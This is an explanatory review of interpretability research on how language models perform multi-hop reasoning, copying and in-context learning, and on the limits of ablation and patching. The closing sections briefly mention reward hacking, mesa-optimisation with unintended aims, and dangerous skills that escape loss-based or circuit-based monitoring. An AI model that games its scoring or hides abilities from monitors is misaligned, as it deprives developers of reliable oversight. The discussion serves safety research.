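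Ordinary language models may still be able to use such a fact, because their training data may describe it in many contexts, including some that give the upper layers practice in using it. Ye and colleagues say that knowledge in language models is much richer than in their task and probably interacts in other ways. They call their findings preliminary guidance.

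## Where multi-step reasoning happens inside trained language models

In Wang and colleagues' small networks, the lower layers retrieved the first fact and the upper layers retrieved the second. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to retrieve facts in a similar order, but the evidence is less exact because nobody knows in advance where such a model stores a fact or how many ways it can reach an answer.

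### Finding the bridge entity

A model completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" has enough information by the end of the song title to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens at this position in Llama 2 models, converting the vector in each layer into token probabilities. They checked whether the first token of Wonder's name was more probable than in the same sentence about "Thriller", or in one that replaced "singer" with another relation.

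For the second hop, they shifted the vector in the direction that made Wonder's name more probable. If the model uses the singer to find the mother, its predictions should then move closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded in the best layer, over 45,595 prompts.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
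|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Both hops succeeded on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the smallest model, the figure was 46% when the song changed. Two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the separate rates.

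The results varied greatly between types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) showed the pathway in more than 64% of cases. Yang and colleagues report 80% rather than 64%, but 80% was their threshold for a single hop, and the threshold for both hops together was 0.8², or 64%.

The logit lens can miss an entity that a layer represents in a different form from the last layer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) therefore used Patchscopes, which decodes a vector with a second prompt. This prompt lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with "x". The experimenters replace the internal state at "x" with the vector they want to read and let the model continue. If the model generates text about John Lennon, for example, the vector encoded him.

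In Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the song title around layer 8, on average, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 17. Across six models, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in 46–75% of correctly answered questions and the answer in 71–86%. These rates come from a generous test that tried every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time.

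The logit lens and Patchscopes place the first hop at very different depths. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the logit lens signal for the bridge entity was strongest in the last layer, while Patchscopes first detected the entity around layer 9. These results are compatible if the model identifies the entity early but only later represents it in a form close to an output token.

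Information about the first hop must also reach the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer using Patchscopes and the logit lens, and by blocking attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time. They detected it with at least one of these methods in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

The model may transfer something other than the bridge entity itself. In three of the six models, the answer became readable at the final position before the bridge entity did, on average. These averages can cover different questions, but they don't fit the idea that the final position always receives "John Lennon" and then looks up his spouse.

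### When the first hop comes too late

A model can correctly answer who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his marriage. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the model again. This "back-patching" lets the model process the vector with its lower layers again, much like the second pass of a looped network.

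The table includes only questions that the model answered incorrectly even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately. The repair columns show how often the model gave the right answer after back-patching at the end of the first hop or at the end of the question.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable, right answers | Bridge entity first readable, wrong answers | Repaired at end of first hop | Repaired at end of question |
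|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues count a repair if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. The percentages show what the best choice of layers could achieve. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method.

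The evidence that lateness causes the failures is also mixed. In three models, the bridge entity appeared clearly later when the answer was wrong. The smaller Llama 2 showed almost no difference, and in the other two models the entity appeared slightly earlier. One of these two, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest repair rate, so back-patching must also fix failures with other causes.

Many failures seem to arise at or after the second hop. In the Llama models, back-patching worked slightly better at the end of the question, mostly when it moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one. This fits the idea that the second hop sometimes needs knowledge stored only in the lower layers. But in 33–65% of the questions that the models got wrong, Patchscopes decoded the right answer from the final position, so a model may find the right answer and still output a different one.

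Research by Yu and colleagues, described in the survey by Pan and colleagues, suggests that the bridge entity can compete with the correct answer. In many failures, upper-layer information favoured the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighed the answer. For example, the model might name Lennon instead of his spouse. Yu and colleagues added a form of attention that lets lower layers reuse information from higher ones, and accuracy on two-hop questions improved substantially.

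### Replacing Texas with California

A bridge entity can be readable inside a model even if the model never uses it. A stronger test is to replace the entity with another and see whether the answer changes to match. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic that correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas.

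They first trained a set of 30 million "features" to substitute for the model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a single prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, which gives a network they call an attribution graph. To make the graph readable, they removed the weakest connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

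In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to the answer that works alongside these two steps.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

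Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features found in a matching prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. It does not show how much that step contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough intervention can override a shortcut that normally affects the answer. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the new place was not a US state.

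*ADAG* (2026), which describes a way to label attribution graphs automatically, tests the same question on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most of the listed interventions left "Austin" with a probability above 90%, but altering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93%. This is what one would expect if the model had completed the first hop but not the second. The graph also contained many weak groups about other states that hardly affected the answer.

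#### How much an attribution graph explains

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure covers many kinds of prompt, so it is not a success rate for two-hop questions. They chose their published examples from the successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute is also imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an 18-layer model, using tokens that the model predicted correctly but without high confidence. Replacing the MLPs with the largest substitute left the most likely next token unchanged only half the time. For a single prompt, they add correction terms that restore the original output exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms.

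Removing weak connections from the graph typically leaves a tenth of its features and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The pruned graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did.

### Answers that skip the bridge

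To limit shortcuts, Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from half the prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". But this filter does not catch every direct association between the song and Yoko Ono.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) filtered their questions more strictly. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the starting entity. They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions, counting a question only if the model could correctly state both of the facts it required when asked for them separately.

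| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, no written steps | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the choice of questions, because about 96% of them have a year as the bridge entity. For example, one question might be who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8% of all questions right, so its main difficulty was combining the facts without writing out the steps.

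Average accuracy was about three times higher on a comparison set of similar questions built without the exclusions. Shortcuts probably explain much of this difference, but the excluded facts may also have been better known and easier to combine. In an older test about celebrities, the starting entity and answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of the questions, which makes a shortcut possible but does not prove that a model used one.

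In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which matches the scores. The researchers speculate that facts about countries may appear together more often in training data, which could make them easier to combine.

The study also tested 557 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, whose full training data is public. In 12 of the 13 cases where the model combined two facts, it learned to answer the two separate questions before the combined one. The combined question's starting entity and final answer had never appeared together in any training sequence. This analysis tracked the model's answers and not its circuits, so it can't show when the lower-layer and upper-layer steps formed or whether either formed abruptly. Finding out would require tests such as Patchscopes and feature swaps at many checkpoints.

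### Carrying information between written steps

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied chain of thought in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The questions used made-up words so the model could not rely on stored facts. For example, the model might be asked whether Max is bright, given that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright.

In one study of a 32-layer model, researchers divided the model's written answer into ten predictions. Some choose the next statement, some copy a word, and others draw a conclusion, such as that Max is a tumpus. To see where the model connects related words, they trained a small classifier to tell from two words' vectors whether the prompt linked them. It worked best on vectors from around layers 10 to 15. The attention heads that write the answer directly were all in layer 16 or later.

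Several heads wrote the same answer but read it from different places. Some read it from the original question, others from the steps the model had already written, and a few from the worked examples, where the same made-up word could have a different role. The model therefore used its chain of thought, particularly when drawing conclusions, but also had other ways to reach the answer.

#### Do induction heads take part?

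Dutta and colleagues think that mechanisms like induction heads work together in this task. To draw the conclusion about Max, the model must match a word with an earlier statement and retrieve what followed, which is close to ordinary induction. The heads they identified from this step also supported the steps that choose and copy words.

They then replaced the outputs of the less important heads with averages. Depending on the step, they could disable 475 to 663 of the 1,024 heads this way and keep 88–100% of the predictions that the intact model got right. For the first real conclusion, they left 549 heads working and kept 93% of those predictions. When they also disabled more important heads, accuracy fell quickly on that step and on the choice of where to start.

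These results suggest that induction-like heads take part in the reasoning, but don't isolate the effect of removing those heads. Dutta and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on drawing a conclusion, not by prefix matching on random tokens, so their ranking can include heads that do something other than induction. They also studied only one model and one type of problem, and did not examine the role of MLPs.

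#### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, found a more precise circuit by training two-layer transformers with one head per layer. One task is to read $L$ bits and then write, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is even (0) or odd (1). If $x_t$ is the bit and $s_t$ the written result, then

$$s_t = (s_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 2, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the network should write 1, 1, 0, 1. Each result depends on the next input bit and the previous result, which is the token the network has just written.

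The first head attends to the marker at the end of the input and retrieves its position, $L+1$. The current position is $L+t$, so the network can calculate

$$t = (L+t) - (L+1) + 1$$

The second head attends to position $t$ and retrieves the right bit, which the MLP then combines with the previous result. In this circuit, the previous result is already at the current position, and the heads retrieve the next input. This differs from Pan and colleagues' description of iteration heads as attending to results the model has already written.

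Like an induction head, an iteration head depends on a head in an earlier layer. It attends by position rather than content, and the earlier head contributes to its query. For an induction head, the earlier head is a previous-token head, which changes the keys instead.

Accuracy fell to near random when Cabannes and colleagues removed the main focus of either head's attention, but stayed perfect when they kept only the ideal attention patterns. The network could also reuse the circuit. After 200 passes through the data for a related arithmetic task, it learned the bit-counting task in fewer than 30 more, compared with about 1,000 from scratch.

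Accuracy rose in steps during training, and the network learned short sequences quickly. This circuit is not the only solution, since a one-layer transformer also learned to write the correct results. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that language models contain similar circuits for multi-step reasoning, but their experiments used small networks, and they note that attention patterns in large models are much harder to interpret.

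### Copying is easier to locate than reasoning

Researchers have located copying more precisely than either form of reasoning:

| | Copying repeated text | Combining two stored facts | Written reasoning with made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Previous-token heads and induction heads | Often hundreds of features for a single prompt | About 360–550 of 1,024 heads, enough to keep most correct predictions |
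| Spread across layers | An earlier layer and a later one | Bridge entity mostly in lower layers, answer in middle and upper layers | Links between words in the first half, answers from the middle onwards |
| Agreement between methods | Attention scores, ablation and altered training support the same basic circuit | Patchscopes finds the bridge entity much earlier than the logit lens | Several tests show a change near layer 16 |
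| Coverage | Any repeated sequence, even of random tokens | Useful graphs for about a quarter of prompts of all kinds | One model and one type of problem |

The component counts are not directly comparable, because a feature is much smaller than a head, and the heads that Dutta and colleagues left working include many that might be necessary for predicting any text. Copying is not fully explained either, even in the two-layer models that Scherlis and colleagues tested.

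Copying is easier to study than reasoning from stored facts, partly because the same rule applies to every token, so researchers can test it on random sequences. Stored facts differ from question to question, and each may involve different features. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that circuit tracing is still labour-intensive and limited to individual examples, which makes it hard to tell whether the Dallas circuit is typical.

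The methods also leave out different parts of the model. Attribution graphs do not explain why attention heads attend where they do, which is central to copying and to retrieving written steps. Dutta and colleagues' analysis of heads does not cover the MLPs, where models are thought to store many of their facts. A full account of the "Imagine" question would need to explain both attention and the MLPs, because the model must look up two facts and move the result of the first lookup to the end of the question.

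## What a single-mechanism explanation can miss

Saying that a circuit "explains" an ability can mean at least six different things, and each needs its own test. The induction circuit is a tempting explanation for many abilities because researchers understand it better than almost any other part of a language model.

| Claim | Test that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
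| The circuit and the ability appear together | Measure both at closely spaced checkpoints in many runs | Something else may cause both |
| The circuit contributes to the ability | Remove the circuit, and compare with removing as many random components | Other parts may contribute more |
| The ability depends on the circuit | Remove the whole circuit and see whether the ability disappears | The removal may damage something else |
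| The circuit is enough for the ability | Disable everything else and see whether the ability remains | Another circuit may also be enough |
| The ability could not have developed without the circuit | Keep the circuit from forming during training | The altered training may have other effects |
| The circuit does the same job in larger models | Repeat these tests in larger models | The result may hold only for the tested tasks |

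Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another. For instance, few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, but models trained with HAPAX learned abstractive tasks without the usual induction jump.

### Two heads that can do the same job

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can supply the right answer on its own.

| Working heads | Accuracy |
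|---|---|
| A and B | 100% |
| A only | 100% |
| B only | 100% |
| Neither | 0% |

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce an ability. An experimenter who removes one head at a time sees no change and scores both as useless, although removing both destroys the ability. If the experimenter instead removes A and then also removes B, the second removal lowers performance by 100 percentage points, and B appears solely responsible for the ability.

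The opposite happens when a model needs both heads, as with a single previous-token head and a single induction head. Removing either one lowers performance by 100 points, so the two heads' scores add up to 200. The separate scores don't show how the heads interact in either case.

Testing every combination of heads is rarely practical. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. Researchers therefore rank the heads and remove the top-ranked ones together (Crosbie and Shutova; Yin and Steinhardt). This can reveal heads within the group that back each other up, but it misses backups outside the group. If function vector heads can take over from pure induction heads, removing only the induction heads would do little harm even if the model normally uses them. One could test this by removing both groups together and checking whether performance drops by more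 than the sum of the drops from removing each group alone.

### Models that compensate for missing parts

In this example, each head does the same thing whether or not the other is there. In real models, the remaining components can change their behaviour when one is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

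The experimenters measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenters replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of information they might need.

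This was because later layers compensated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers also lowered the preferred answer's logit less than they normally do. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model had trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the earlier explanation that models learn such backups from dropout does not apply to it.

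Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, across several model families. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

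Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the rescaling amplifies the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

Another cause is erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation understates how active the first component was, even though no other component has replaced it.

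Layers also partly cancel each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, many layers write a vector that partly opposes the one written by the layer just before. The cosine similarity between these opposing vectors averaged about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger. A tool such as Patchscopes may therefore detect a bridge entity in one layer that the next layer partly removes, so detecting it does not show that the model later uses it.

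Ablation is still useful despite these findings. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, which leaves some effect to measure. Rushing and Nanda add that circuit analysis only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. Since a few components matter far more than the rest, they will often still rank highest even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance.

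They also observe informally that models don't seem to compensate for losing previous-token and induction heads. If this is generally true, ablations are more reliable for studying copying than for studying many other abilities. Olsson and colleagues' usual method also limits compensation, because it holds attention patterns fixed, so later heads can't attend elsewhere.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

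Even a perfect test of sufficiency may not identify a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, a logic function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

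They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activity. For example, one can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks at once, which might constrain their circuits in a similar way, but nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check.

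The 85 circuits are also not 85 unrelated mechanisms, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. Still, preferring the simplest circuit left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's answers, but it doesn't establish that induction heads produce most in-context learning, because that is a claim about which mechanism the model actually uses.

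An analysis can even find structure where no mechanism exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper shows similarly that, in a language model with random weights, some internal values correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict the review's label from them.

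Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but not every false finding of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks and partly trained checkpoints. A checkpoint from before an ability appeared is a useful control for a circuit that supposedly explains that ability. If the method finds an equally convincing circuit there, the original circuit can't be the explanation.

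### When patching opens a new path

Activation patching can mislead in the other direction, by making an unused part of a network look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units and the output are

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal passes through $h_3$. The first unit has no influence on the output, and the second could influence it but is always zero.

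Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and patches in a value from a run on the input 5. Patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also changes the output to 5, because it changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, which gives $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch transfers part of that difference to $h_2$, which the network never uses on real inputs.

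Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, even though patching the whole layer did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

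The paper doesn't reject patching. It reports that a direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching along that direction made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 75% of the time, and 63% of the time with the corresponding part removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, $h_3$ plainly carries the signal, so it should pass the check. But it fails, because removing the part of its direction that the output weights cancel changes the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They regard such effects as a property of representations spread over many units, not as illusions. They also note that the MLP patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant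 structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to one answer.

Both sides would accept that a successful patch shows that changing a value can change the answer. Showing that the model normally relies on that value requires another test, such as patching or removing the whole component.

### The same steps in different heads

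A description of a circuit can also go out of date as training continues. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the circuit for the same two-name task through the training of Pythia models. In the finished models, some heads detect the repeated name and others pass on a signal to avoid it. "Name mover" heads then copy the other name, while another group makes the repeated name less likely.

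The heads that performed these steps changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Xu found similar turnover among induction heads.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step, they compared the damage from disabling the heads they had identified with the damage from disabling everything that could affect that step. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed fairly stable even when individual heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same steps, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used.

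This is a good argument for circuit analysis, because it suggests findings from one checkpoint or a small model can apply more widely. It also shows that an algorithm is a better unit of explanation than a list of heads. However, the tests used a simple task and one family of models, and they looked for the steps of an algorithm the researchers already knew. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Multi-step reasoning is probably one of those tasks, since a model can often either combine facts or take a shortcut.

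### In-context learning as gradient descent

In late 2022, two groups of researchers proposed a general mechanism of in-context learning other than induction heads. They suggested that a transformer may train a small model on the examples in its prompt. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and the small model exists only in the values the transformer computes as it processes the prompt.

Both groups studied linear regression. The prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $y_i$ is the product of $x_i$ and a hidden vector of weights. The network then has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Gradient descent would start with a guess $w = 0$ and reduce the squared error

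$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

With a step of size $\eta$, the first update and the resulting prediction are

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

A linear attention head also computes the formula on the right, with the new $x$ as the query, each $x_i$ as a key, and each $y_i$ as a value. One attention layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent. If each layer also subtracts the current prediction from every $y_i$, the next layer can perform another step on the remaining error.

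For example, if the pairs are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the hidden weight is 2 and the right answer for $x = 3$ is 6. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer reaches $w = 1$ and predicts 3. The second reaches $w = 1.5$ and predicts 4.5, and each further layer halves the remaining error.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Networks with one linear attention layer that they trained on such prompts learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently because they had learned an improved version of it.

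Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proved in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that transformers can also implement ridge regression, which calculates the weights directly and penalises large ones. The algorithm that best matched their trained networks' predictions changed with the networks' depth and the noise in the data. Comparing predictions can't always identify the algorithm, because gradient descent run for long enough and an exact least-squares calculation give the same answer on noise-free data with enough examples.

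The gradient-descent account also partly overlaps with induction. Suppose each $x_i$ is a token, and different tokens are represented by vectors of length 1 at right angles. Then $x_i \cdot x$ is 1 when the tokens match and 0 otherwise. If each $y_i$ is the token that followed $x_i$, the formula adds up the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. An induction head does much the same, and a previous-token head can supply the pairs of adjacent tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues noted this parallel and suggested that induction could be a special case of their mechanism.

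#### Objections from pretrained models

Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi disputed that findings about these networks apply to language models in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (first released in 2023). They pointed out that the earlier experiments trained networks specifically on prompts full of worked examples, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. The weights in the hand-built constructions also look unlike those of real language models.

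One study compared putting examples in the prompt of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed its predictions in different ways. They also differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. An update that averages over all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers often depend on the order of the examples in its prompt.

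These results count against the idea that putting examples in a prompt is equivalent to ordinary training on them. They don't rule out every version of this idea, since a model might apply gradient descent to some small internal model, or process the examples in sequence. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. The constructions prove that a transformer can learn in context by gradient descent, and the small networks show that training can lead to this. Neither shows that gradient descent produces most in-context learning in language models.

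The dispute also matters for safety because some researchers worry about mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model develops its own optimisation process, possibly with aims its developers did not intend. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of mesa-optimisation and took induction heads to be the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models, but von Oswald and colleagues called their trained networks mesa-optimisers. The same computation can sometimes fit both descriptions, so finding induction heads does not rule out internal optimisation. Even so, an optimiser that fits a line to the examples in a prompt is very far from pursuing unintended aims.

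### Abrupt changes as warning signs

Olsson and colleagues argued that abrupt changes matter for safety because unwanted behaviour could appear as suddenly as in-context learning did. Their example is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the intended task. If such behaviour can emerge within a small part of training or between one model size and the next, developers have little time to prepare. Olsson and colleagues hoped that studying one abrupt change closely would help with others.

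The induction jump is useful for this because it is large, happens early and occurs in small models. But it would be a mistake to treat the induction circuit, or the bump in the loss when it forms, as a warning that other abilities are about to emerge.

A developer who treats the bump as a warning that the model can now learn any task from examples could be too early, because abstractive learning mostly came later in the models of Şahin and colleagues.

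The more serious risk is wrongly assuming that a model has no dangerous skills. Function vector heads keep developing long after the bump, and a dangerous skill could affect too few tokens to show in the average loss. It may also appear only in a later phase of training, just as Sun and colleagues' model suddenly began to succeed during reinforcement learning.

Monitoring a known circuit for a particular ability would be more specific, but it can fail too. Someone who monitored only the early name mover in the 160-million-parameter model would have seen it stop working at 30 billion tokens and might have concluded that the model had lost the ability. Disabling a head may also fail to remove an unwanted ability, because other components may compensate, perhaps only on prompts that nobody tested. Developers therefore also need to test the behaviour itself, with many different prompts and at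 closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat the tests after any attempt to remove it.
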